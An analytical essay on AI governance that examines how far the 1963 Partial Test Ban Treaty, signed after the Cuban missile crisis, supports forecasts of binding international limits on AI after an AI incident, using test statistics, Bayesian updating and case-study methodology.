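# How much the 1963 test ban tells us about binding limits after an AI incident

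## The 1963 precedent and the argument drawn from it

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, agreeing not to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. This was a little over nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, which was the closest the two superpowers came to nuclear war. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow had also signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct communications link between them.

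The sequence interests people who work on AI governance (the laws, treaties and institutions that might control artificial intelligence) because it looks as if it could happen again. Two hostile governments were badly frightened, and within a year they had accepted a legal limit on their most dangerous technology. An AI disaster or near miss might push the United States and China to do the same.

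In *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, the journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026) reported that many people were drawing parallels between the AI race and the missile crisis, though she saw no truce coming in the AI race. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws warnings about controlling AI from the test-ban talks. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, treats the missile crisis as a near-catastrophe that seems to have led to international arms control in stages, from the hotline and the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement in 1972. This is still only one case, and how far it should change anyone's estimate depends on what happened in those months and on what the argument claims.

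### From Cuba to Moscow

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed nuclear missile launch sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted President John F. Kennedy to order an air strike and then an invasion, while other advisers preferred stern warnings. On 22 October Kennedy ordered a naval "quarantine" of the island, a word that avoided the legal implication of a state of war, and announced it on television that evening. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, describes a stalemate by 26 October, with American forces at DEFCON 2, an alert level that meant war was imminent. On the 27th Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Washington prepared to attack within days. The next morning the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy had offered to guarantee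 that the United States would not attack Cuba, and his brother Robert had privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would soon remove its missiles from Turkey too.

Both leaders turned to disarmament the same day, in letters of 28 October that the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces in part. Khrushchev proposed continuing their exchange of views on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy answered that priority should go to the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". Negotiations on tests had begun seven years earlier, in a United Nations subcommittee in May 1955.

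The hotline came first. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a standing conference in Geneva, proposing communications links between major capitals for use in a crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), shows that the idea predated the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union had both included better communications between heads of government in their disarmament proposals in the spring and summer of 1962. The two countries signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and it took effect immediately. The annex in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provides for telegraph equipment with page printers, although popular accounts tend to describe a telephone at each end. Messages from Moscow would be in Russian and those from Washington in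 English.

In June 1963 Kennedy announced high-level talks in Moscow. Their stated aim was a comprehensive ban, which would include underground tests. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech also quotes his promise that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev presided over the opening session on 15 July, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). Ten days later the delegations initialled a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

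The foreign ministers signed the test ban treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, the US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these dates. Even the archival citation in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates the document 26 July, the day Kennedy presented it on television, although the treaty's closing lines give 5 August. The hotline agreement was signed 235 days after Khrushchev announced that the missiles would leave, and the test ban 281 days after.

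### The argument in numbered steps

The usual telling packs a causal claim into a sentence. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, writes that Kennedy and Khrushchev, alarmed by how close they had come to nuclear Armageddon, went on to negotiate several agreements. The Office of the Historian likewise lists the hotline and the first steps towards a test ban as results of the crisis. Getting from there to a forecast about AI takes more steps than either sentence has room for:

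1. In October 1962 a frightening event occurred.
2. Binding limits on nuclear weapons followed.
3. The event produced those limits.
4. A serious AI incident would resemble the missile crisis in the respects that mattered.
5. So binding limits on AI would probably follow a serious AI incident.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or visibly comes close to it. A warning shot is an AI incident, short of a global catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger believable to the public and to governments. Not every serious incident is a warning shot. For example, a faulty system might cost a bank a fortune without convincing anyone of a wider danger. The Option Space uses "warning shot" more loosely, to include the discovery of the ozone hole and arguably the release of ChatGPT. The narrower sense fits the comparison with the Cuban missile crisis better, because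 people in October 1962 were alarmed that they might be killed that week.

A binding limit is a legal obligation between states that restricts what they or their companies may build, test or deploy. A national law does not qualify, because it binds only one country and that country's parliament can repeal it alone. Summit declarations without legal force, such as the one from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, do not qualify either, and nor do promises to talk or share information.

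People who distrust the precedent often dispute different premises. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. One objection to premise 2 is that the test ban limited rather little, which depends partly on definitions and partly on how tests are counted. Historians who explain the treaty by public fear of fallout, or by the long negotiations before the crisis, dispute premise 3. Others dispute premise 4 because they think missiles and software differ too much, for instance in how easily one government can check what another is doing.

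A statistician would doubt the inference itself. Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, they give little support for the "probably" in the conclusion, because together they describe one event, and other disasters have led to weaker agreements or to none. More cases would answer this doubt, but citing another expert on the crisis would not.

The doubts about each premise also compound. Someone who gives premises 2, 3 and 4 a 70% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, should see a chance of about 34% that all three hold (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The precedent therefore supports binding limits on AI less than any single premise would suggest. That does not make such limits improbable, since they could come for reasons unrelated to Cuba.

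### Three grades of outcome

The crisis led to both the hotline and the test ban, but these are very different kinds of agreement between two states. A rough three-step scale distinguishes them.

| Step | What the states promise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication link | To keep a channel open | Hotline Agreement, 1963 |
| 2. Duty to notify or assist | To warn or help others when something goes wrong | Nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl, 1986 |
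| 3. Limit on the activity | To refrain from doing certain things | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |

The Hotline Agreement is on the lowest step. It required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require anyone to send a message. In its working paper of December 1962, the United States had argued against specifying in advance all the situations in which the link might be used. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" on the day it was signed and hoped for more encompassing measures later. The channel with China for AI incidents, which the United States announced in September 2026, also belongs on this step.

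The steps differ in how much a state has to give up, not in legal force. The hotline memorandum and the Chernobyl conventions bound the states that joined them just as the test ban did. A link requires some equipment, and a duty to notify causes some embarrassment at a bad moment. A limit stops a government or its companies from doing something they would otherwise have done, and perhaps badly wanted to do, which is why only the top step counts as a binding limit. A forecaster who asks whether "an international agreement" would follow an AI incident, without specifying the step, will count the hotline as a success and be too optimistic about limits.

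### How much the test ban limited

The 1963 treaty was binding, but it covered only some nuclear tests. Article I forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground explosions as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing country's borders. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

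In *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) called the treaty "a specific and solemn legal obligation" but acknowledged that it would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war. He explained that it prohibited only tests that the United States could police by itself, without control posts, on-site inspections or an international body. The treaty did not cover underground tests because telling a small explosion from an earthquake seemed to require inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet government would not accept the inspection that a wider ban required.

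The table below shows what followed, using totals of the yearly figures for each country in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests and the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| Country | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
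| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| All three | 457 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

Among the three original parties, test explosions of the kind the treaty banned fell from 457 to none, so the treaty set a real limit and they kept to it. It also did what much of the public had wanted, because fear of radioactive fallout had driven years of protest. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

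Testing did not stop after the treaty, or even slow down much. The three parties carried out 1,199 underground explosions from 1964 until the last American test in 1992, about 41 a year, compared with an average of about 31 tests a year of all kinds from 1945 to 1963. A moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961 and the slow start of the 1940s lower the earlier average somewhat. Worldwide, 1,456 of 2,056 tests, or roughly seven in ten, took place after 1963, according to the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Some of the underground tests also leaked radioactive material into the air.

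Kennedy had predicted that the treaty would "radically reduce the nuclear testing which would otherwise be conducted". The test totals do not refute this, because nobody knows how many tests there would have been without the treaty, and no later year came close to the 177 that the three countries conducted in 1962. But the totals provide little support for his prediction either.

The arms race also continued after the treaty. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 25,540 US warheads at the end of fiscal year 1962 and 28,133 a year later. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and did not fall below its 1963 level until 1969. A treaty on tests had never promised to limit stockpiles. But people who hope an AI incident would lead to limits usually want limits that slow the development of dangerous systems, and by that standard the 1963 treaty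 was at best a partial success. A similarly narrow AI treaty might ban one conspicuous, easily detected practice while laboratories continued their other work.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Saying that the precedent "supports" a forecast is vague. Probability theory offers a more exact description that needs only three terms, which an everyday example can illustrate.

Suppose someone wonders on a Saturday whether the neighbours have gone away for the weekend. They go away about one weekend in five, so the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, is 20%. The neighbours' car is not in the drive that day. When they are away, the car is gone 90% of the time. When they are at home, it is still gone 30% of the time because they go shopping and visit friends. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the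 rival hypothesis is true, so here it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3.

Out of 100 weekends, the neighbours are away for 20, and the car is missing on 18 of those. They are at home for 80, and the car is missing on 24. So the car is missing on 42 weekends in all, and on 18 of them the neighbours are away. The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 18 out of 42, or 43%. The same sum is quicker in odds:

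posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds were 1 to 4, and three times that is 3 to 4, which is again 43%. The missing car has more than doubled the probability that the neighbours are away, but they are still more likely to be at home.

Suppose the evidence had been dark windows at three in the morning. Windows are dark at that hour whether people are away or asleep, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the estimate would hardly move. The house might look deserted, but the calculation doesn't take into account how striking the evidence is.

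One hypothesis might be that governments usually answer a frightening near miss with binding limits, and its rival that they seldom do. The 1963 test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. How strongly it supports the first hypothesis depends on the ratio between the treaty's probability under the first hypothesis and its probability under the second. People who find the precedent impressive tend to consider only the first probability, which is high. But the superpowers had been negotiating about tests since 1955 and might have concluded something in 1963 anyway, so the treaty is not very surprising even if near misses seldom lead to limits. The more probable the treaty was without any such tendency, the closer the ratio comes to 1 and the weaker the evidence for the first hypothesis.

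### The conditional forecast and the uplift

It is also unclear which probability the precedent is supposed to change, because the question "Would an AI incident lead to binding limits?" can refer to either of two.

The conditional forecast is the probability of binding limits given that an incident happens. The uplift is the difference the incident makes:

uplift = P(limits, if an incident happens) − P(limits, if none happens)

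The chance of binding limits on AI after a serious incident is different from how much the incident raises that chance, and a forecast can be high on one and low on the other. Suppose one forecaster gives limits a 40% chance by some date if an incident happens and 35% if none does, while another gives 15% and 2%. The first is much more hopeful about limits after an incident, but the second thinks incidents matter more, because an incident raises the second forecaster's estimate by 13 percentage points and the first's by only 5.

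A company planning for the rules it might face after a disaster needs the conditional forecast, while anyone counting on a disaster to change politics needs the uplift. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as saying "I hope this year we get a warning shot". That hope makes sense only if the uplift is large enough to justify the harm. A high conditional forecast would not be enough, because the limits might have been coming anyway.

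The numbered argument mixes a conditional forecast with a claim about uplift. The forecast is its conclusion, that limits would probably follow an incident. The claim about uplift is premise 3, that the crisis produced the treaty. If limits regularly followed frightening events, for whatever reason, that regularity would be enough to support the forecast without premise 3. But a single case can't establish a regularity, so the argument depends on the causal claim.

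The state of the talks before the missile crisis matters a good deal to that story. On 28 September 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about ending nuclear tests, according to the archival note to *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The same note dates Kennedy's reply to 8 October, six days before the U-2 photographed the missile sites. In that reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy wrote that the two sides already seemed to agree about tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and were "within striking distance" of a treaty on all three. He wanted it ready by 1 January 1963.

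The treaty eventually covered those three environments. If a well-informed reader of that letter would have given such a treaty a 50% chance by the end of 1963, the crisis could have raised that chance by at most 50 percentage points. It could also have raised it by much less, or lowered it. The January target passed without a treaty, and it isn't obvious that nearly going to war would speed up a negotiation. The Option Space allows that an AI warning shot could also be counterproductive if powerful states saw an advantage in acting alone.

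One thing changed between the letter and the treaty. In the autumn of 1962 Khrushchev wanted the partial ban to come with a five-year moratorium on underground tests, and Kennedy refused to send the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the two sides failed to agree about underground testing. The treaty of August 1963 has unlimited duration and contains no moratorium. Kennedy told the public that it reflected no concessions by either side, but Moscow seems to have conceded this point. If the crisis helped bring about the treaty, this is one of the few places in the record that could show it.

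## How far one observation can move a probability

Even if all four premises of the argument from 1963 were true, a forecaster would have one clear success and would still have to turn it into a probability.

The calculation about the neighbours' car compared only two hypotheses, but estimating a frequency involves many more. Binding limits might follow 5% of serious scares, or 30%, or 90%, and a single treaty is some evidence about each of these possibilities. Statisticians usually handle this with the beta-binomial model, which extends an eighteenth-century rule.

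### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to know how probable it was that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial either succeeds or fails, that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that one trial's result does not affect another's. He also treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable at the start. On those assumptions, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

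(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Before any trials this gives 1/2. After one trial, if it succeeded, it gives 2/3.

It takes no calculus to check the 2/3. Pick three numbers at random between 0 and 1 and call them p, A and B. The first trial succeeds if A is smaller than p, and the second succeeds if B is smaller than p. The three numbers can fall in six orders, all equally probable. If the first trial succeeded, only three of those orders remain, written here from smallest to largest:

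- A, B, p
- B, A, p
- A, p, B

B is smaller than p in two of the three, so the second trial has a 2/3 chance of succeeding.

The formula gives the same answer as a plain tally would if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. The beta-binomial model lets a forecaster choose how many of these imaginary cases to start with. A prior written Beta(a, b) is worth a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, and its average is a ÷ (a + b). Laplace's own starting point is Beta(1, 1). Real cases simply join the count:

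Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + successes, b + failures)

This again follows from the likelihood ratio. A success is nine times as probable if p is 90% as if p is 10%, so one success multiplies the ratio of the weight on 90% to the weight on 10% by nine.

These assumptions fit treaties poorly. Scares differ in size and governments remember earlier ones, so we can hardly treat p as constant or the trials as independent. The model also requires cases chosen without regard to their outcome, but people cite 1963 because a treaty followed.

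### One success and four priors

The table shows how the same single success would change four forecasters' probabilities. The last column shows the probability each would reach by scoring the event as a failure instead.

| Prior | Imaginary cases | Before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
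| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 100 | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.099 |

Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts much of its weight near 0 and near 1, which suits a forecaster who suspects that limits either nearly always follow a scare or hardly ever do. One success raises that forecaster's probability by 25 percentage points, compared with less than one point for a forecaster who starts with Beta(10, 90).

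The size of the step depends on two things, the prior average m and the number of imaginary cases N:

increase after one success = (1 − m) ÷ (N + 1)

One success raises the Beta(1, 9) forecaster's probability by 0.9 ÷ 11, or about 8 points, and the Beta(10, 90) forecaster's by 0.9 ÷ 101, or about 0.9 points. Both start at 10%, but the Beta(10, 90) forecaster would need ten successes in a row to reach the 18% that the Beta(1, 9) forecaster reaches after one.

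How far 1963 should move a forecaster's probability depends on the strength of the prior as well as the percentage. It helps to ask what the forecaster would think after ten more scares without any limits. A Beta(1, 9) prior would fall from 10% to 5%, while a Beta(10, 90) prior would fall only to 9%. Forecasters whose estimates would hardly change have a strong prior, whether or not they can say where it came from.

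The choice among these priors is a matter of judgement. Beta(10, 90) would suit someone who had studied a hundred comparable scares, but there have probably not been that many. Beta(1, 1) would suit someone who knew nothing about the history of arms control. A weight of around ten cases seems fairer for a well-read forecaster. With that weight, one unqualified success raises a 10% estimate by about 8 percentage points and a 30% estimate by about 6. Any discount for the differences between missiles and software would reduce these increases.

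The last column matters because the test ban still allowed underground testing. Someone asking about limits that slow the development of a technology could fairly count 1963 as a failure. That choice of definition shifts the answer by as much as the case itself does, since the Beta(1, 9) forecaster's probability would then fall to 9% instead of rising to 18%.

A strong prior also limits how far evidence can move a probability when there are only two hypotheses. Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, set out a Bayesian way of combining data across many cases with evidence from inside a few of them. Their supplementary materials use the example of a smoking gun. Innocent people are seldom seen holding one after a murder, but most of the people found with one can still be innocent. Suppose the police check a thousand people, of whom one is guilty and holds the gun, and 1% of the innocent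 happen to be holding one as well. The police will find about eleven people with smoking guns, ten of them innocent. Humphreys and Jacobs estimate that we learn most from a clue of this sort when the prior is roughly 20% to 40%.

### Refuting "never" and estimating "how often"

The Partial Test Ban Treaty alone refutes the universal claim that rivals never agree to binding limits after a scare. It refutes the claim that a scare never *produces* limits only if the crisis caused the treaty. Levy's *Case Studies: Types, Designs, and Logics of Inference*, a survey of how political scientists use case studies, explains that where measurement error is low, even a single case can falsify a claim about a necessary or a sufficient condition. Levy describes a case that merely shows something to be possible as the empirical equivalent of an existence proof in mathematics.

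An existence proof can justify a large update, but only for people who seriously doubted that the thing was possible. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over all frequencies, as Laplace did. This forecaster puts the chance of limits after the next scare at 25%. One success rules out "never" and raises the estimate to Laplace's 2/3, an increase of 42 points, which is far more than in any row of the table. Most of that increase comes from ruling out "never", and that part doesn't apply to someone who already thought such agreements were possible.

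A single case is much less useful for estimating a frequency. After one success, the forecaster who began at Beta(1, 1) has a mean estimate of 67% for p, but should put a 95% chance on p being between 16% and 99%, and a 25% chance on limits following fewer than half of all scares. Even ten cases with seven successes would only narrow the 95% range to between 39% and 89%.

People who cite the 1963 test ban tend to go from saying that binding limits can follow an incident, which the precedent supports, to saying that they probably will. The second claim depends on how often incidents lead to binding limits, and one case is almost no evidence of that.

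Even two cases can look more informative than this when the hypotheses are stark. Humphreys and Jacobs give an example about authoritarian governments and economic crises. The first hypothesis is that every such government collapses if a crisis comes and survives if it does not. The second is that half the governments collapse whether or not a crisis comes. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and each government has a 50% chance of a crisis. A researcher draws two governments at random and finds one with a crisis and a collapse and one with neither. The chance of drawing such a pair is 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so the probability of the first rises to 80%.

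That is a large update from two cases, and it depends on ignoring intermediate possibilities, such as crises bringing down a third of governments. It also depends on including the government that had no crisis, since the one with a crisis and a collapse would have raised the estimate only to 67% by itself. The 1963 precedent is a single case of a crisis followed by the outcome, with no comparable calm period to set against it. It is therefore even weaker evidence of how much a scare raises the probability of binding limits than it is for the conditional forecast.

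### Are some cases worth more than others?

Political scientists care about this problem because many of their classic studies concern one country or one crisis. In 1975 Harry Eckstein argued that a well-chosen "crucial case" could test a theory. Levy describes two kinds. In a least-likely case, conditions are so unfavourable to the theory that its success is impressive. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song in which Sinatra says that if he can make it in New York, he can make it anywhere. In a most-likely case, conditions favour the theory so strongly that its failure is damaging. The opposite results teach little, because the theory was expected to fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

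Levy's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. Graham Allison's 1971 study treated it as a most-likely case for the theory that a state acts like one rational person, because a government has most reason to act that way in a nuclear confrontation. It was also a least-likely case for theories about bureaucratic routine and infighting. The evidence appeared to contradict many of the rational-actor predictions and to fit the bureaucratic theories. This raised scholars' confidence in the bureaucratic theories well beyond Cuba, whereas similar findings about routine budgeting would have surprised no one.

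The test ban could be a crucial case for the claim that scares push rivals into limits. Suppose the claim initially has a 20% probability. If the treaty had a 50% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the claim's probability rises to 71%. If those chances were 80% and 50%, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises to 29%.

The 1963 test ban seems closer to a most-likely case for agreement than a least-likely one. The hostility between the superpowers makes it look like a least-likely case, but the two sides were close to agreement before the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty was popular and needed no inspectors. It is hard to think of a limit on nuclear weapons that would have been easier to agree to, so the treaty's success should impress people less than it usually does.

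Levy also says that a crucial case needs a theory with fairly precise predictions and a researcher who specifies beforehand which evidence would count against it. The 1963 test ban does not meet these conditions, since nobody who cites it as a precedent for AI specified before the Moscow talks which outcome would count against their theory.

Rohlfing reports that Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen reject the use of most-likely and least-likely cases for process tracing, which means following a chain of events step by step within one case.

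In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson made a more basic objection, that comparing a few cases works only if causes are deterministic, do not interact, and are measured with little error. Social causes rarely meet these conditions. Drunk driving causes accidents, but many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober ones crash, so a scholar comparing two or three journeys could easily conclude that drink is harmless. Likewise, if scares only raise the odds of a treaty, one scare followed by a treaty is weak evidence that scares lead to treaties.

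The test ban may also be unrepresentative, and more detail about it cannot resolve that doubt. In *Techniques for Choosing Cases*, Gerring concedes that a case study can never definitively settle whether its case is typical. Gerring also notes that extreme cases often become the model for a whole category, because people define concepts by their extremes. People remember the missile crisis because it is the extreme case of a nuclear scare, which makes it a poor guide to what governments do after ordinary scares.

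Organisations have to learn from rare events anyway. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they do it, and how they balance the need to agree on an interpretation against the need for a correct one. This matters here because official historians and foreign-policy institutes already share the story that "Cuba led to the test ban", and a shared story is useful to them whether or not it is accurate.

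March and colleagues describe two strategies for learning more from a small sample. One is to experience the rare event more richly, by examining more of its details from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience, for instance by treating near misses and imagined alternatives as if they were history. An analyst could imagine the Moscow talks twenty times and count how often they fail. This can expose a careless assumption, but the results come from the analyst's own beliefs and add no real treaties to the sample.

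### Many clues inside one case

Bayesian political scientists have a better answer to Lieberson, which is that one case can contain many observations. A historian of the test ban has letters, memoranda, drafts and dates, and each has some probability under every rival explanation.

In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett praises Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman's *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022) for showing how this could work for every piece of evidence in a case. They measure each clue in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 2 is about 3. Because likelihood ratios multiply, an analyst can add the decibels, provided the clues are independent or the analyst allows for their overlap.

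The numbers in this example are invented. Khrushchev dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests some time after the crisis. Suppose this was three times as likely if the crisis mattered as if it didn't, which adds about 5 decibels of evidence. The target date of 1 January 1963 passed without a treaty. Suppose that was half as likely if the crisis mattered, which subtracts about 3 decibels. Together they give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves a probability of 50% to 60%. A historian with fifty such clues might end up nearly certain on the basis of one case.

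This is a good reply to the charge that a single case cannot support a causal explanation. Its value for predicting the next case is much less clear, and the symposium that included Bennett's review contains a sharp exchange about that.

Jacobs, who co-wrote *Mixing Methods*, pointed out that Fairfield and Charman add up three strong clues in the same way whether they come from one country or three. Their example was the theory that independent community leaders, rather than causes such as economic decline, explain why people in South-East Asian autocracies mobilise for democracy. The evidence came from the Philippines and Vietnam. If that evidence favours the theory, confidence in it rises for Thailand and Malaysia too, although nobody has looked at either. Jacobs added that one could reword the theory to cover every autocracy in the world and the same clues would support it just as strongly.

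Fairfield and Charman answered that generalising takes further hypotheses and tests. Suppose a "patchwork" rival holds that community leaders matter in the Philippines and Vietnam, while economic decline matters everywhere else. This rival and the original theory predict the same thing in the Philippines, so evidence from there cannot separate them, but evidence from Burma can.

Their answer rescues the method and is bad news for the precedent. Compare two hypotheses about scares:

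- A serious scare pushes rivals into binding limits on dangerous technologies, AI included.
- A serious scare pushed rivals into binding limits on nuclear tests in 1963, and does no such thing for AI.

Both hypotheses predict every letter and memorandum of 1962 and 1963 equally well. Each document therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them, as would a thousand such documents combined, so the choice depends on the prior. Fairfield and Charman would follow Occam's razor, starting with the simple, uniform hypothesis and complicating it only when it fails to explain the evidence. Bennett assumes that simple hypotheses with a broad reach are rare in social life. Bennett's starting point looks safer for a technology that has produced no treaty to study, but the archives of 1963 cannot settle the choice.

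Close study of the 1963 test ban can still help a forecaster decide how the case should count. At most, it can show that the ban was a full success, which the Beta(1, 9) forecaster already assumed in going from 10% to 18%. Further evidence that the ban succeeded still counts as only one success.

The other benefit is knowledge of the mechanism. If the documents showed that the crisis led to the ban by frightening two leaders personally, a forecaster could ask whether an AI incident would frighten today's leaders in the same way. If the crisis instead made a concession on underground tests politically possible, the forecaster would look for a similar obstacle in AI talks. But Levy notes that such an inference is most secure when each causal step is a regularity confirmed by other cases. Much of the support for the prediction then comes from those other cases.

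In a later chapter, also called *Mixing methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs recast their approach so that evidence within a case and evidence across cases are both inputs to one causal model, which makes the two hard to separate. Someone still has to specify in the model how far missiles and software share the same causes.

### Counting 1963 twice

All these calculations treat the test ban as news, and it has been in the history books for sixty years. The philosopher Clark Glymour described the underlying difficulty, now known as the problem of old evidence, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the drift in 1915, and physicists took this as strong support. Bayes's rule seems to forbid it:

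P(theory, given drift) = P(theory) × P(drift, given theory) ÷ P(drift)

Astronomers were already certain of the drift, so P(drift) was 1, and so was its probability given the theory. The two cancel, leaving the probability of the theory unchanged. Taken literally, this calculation implies that a fact everyone is already certain of can never support a theory.

Forecasters are more likely to make the opposite mistake and count the same treaty more than once. Suppose someone starts with Beta(1, 9), a mean of 10%, and learns about the missile crisis and the test ban at school. The estimate rises to 18%, and over the years it comes to feel like a hunch about how governments behave. The same person then reads an article on the 1963 precedent and updates again, to 25%. A second article raises the estimate to 31%, although all three updates are based on the same treaty.

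Several agreements that trace back to one scare also count as only one success, because each trial in this model is a scare. If the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first strategic arms agreement all resulted from the Cuban missile crisis, counting them as three successes would be a mistake, and would also raise the mean of Beta(1, 9) to 31%.

Surveys of experts can repeat the error on a larger scale. Ten arms control specialists will all know about 1963, and anyone who treats their estimates as independent evidence counts the treaty ten times. Fairfield and Charman warn that conventional wisdom can bias experts in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared bias. They would rather pool experts' knowledge than their opinions, and lay out and weigh the facts openly.

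A forecaster can check whether a prior already reflects the test ban by asking what the estimate for AI would have been if the Moscow talks had collapsed in July 1963 and no ban had followed. If the estimate would have been lower, the prior already reflects the treaty, and reading about it again is no reason to raise the estimate.

The remedy is to build the prior without 1963 and then add the case once. Fairfield and Charman say that ideally one would start from near ignorance, with equal odds on hypotheses of similar complexity, and then add everything known as evidence. They admit that people know far too much to do this in full. They suggest instead either explaining where an informed prior came from, or starting from even odds and reporting the weight of the new evidence separately, so that readers can supply their own priors. They also recommend trying several priors to see how much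 the answer changes.

A forecaster can make a rough estimate by hand, starting from Beta(1, 1) and updating on a list of other serious scares that leaves out Cuba and everything that grew out of it. Choosing that list is a problem in itself, but if it has eight entries and binding limits followed one of them, the prior becomes Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 20%. Counting 1963 as a full success makes it Beta(3, 8) and raises the mean to 27%. If the forecaster publishes both numbers, a reader who would count the test ban as only half a success, or not at all, can adjust the estimate.

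## When it is unclear whether the crisis caused the treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, but historians disagree about how much the crisis had to do with it. In one account, two frightened leaders changed course, while in another they finished a treaty that their diplomats had been working on for years. The surviving letters give some support to both accounts, so anyone who uses 1963 as a precedent has to decide how much weight to give a causal claim that may be wrong.

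### Offers and refusals before Cuba

By October 1962 the idea of a partial ban was more than three years old. Eisenhower (1959), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, suggested first banning tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of fifty kilometres, while negotiators continued to discuss underground and space tests. This first step would not have needed the automatic on-site inspections that had stalled the talks, but Khrushchev rejected it.

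The three nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, when they opened negotiations on a permanent ban in Geneva. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure. The superpowers evidently did not need to come close to war before they stopped testing, but either could resume whenever it liked.

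The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came close to a treaty in 1960. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes an agreement that spring to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and might have done so at a summit in Paris in May. That chance ended after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory on 1 May.

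The United States and Britain put two draft treaties before the disarmament committee in Geneva on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before a U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba. One draft banned all tests, and the other banned tests in the same three environments as the eventual treaty. In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) said they preferred the comprehensive draft but would conclude the narrower one if the parties could agree on nothing broader.

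This draft is the strongest evidence for the view that the crisis made little difference. But the Soviet delegate rejected both texts the same day. According to a Reuter report, *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, he attacked the partial draft as an attempt to legalise underground testing.

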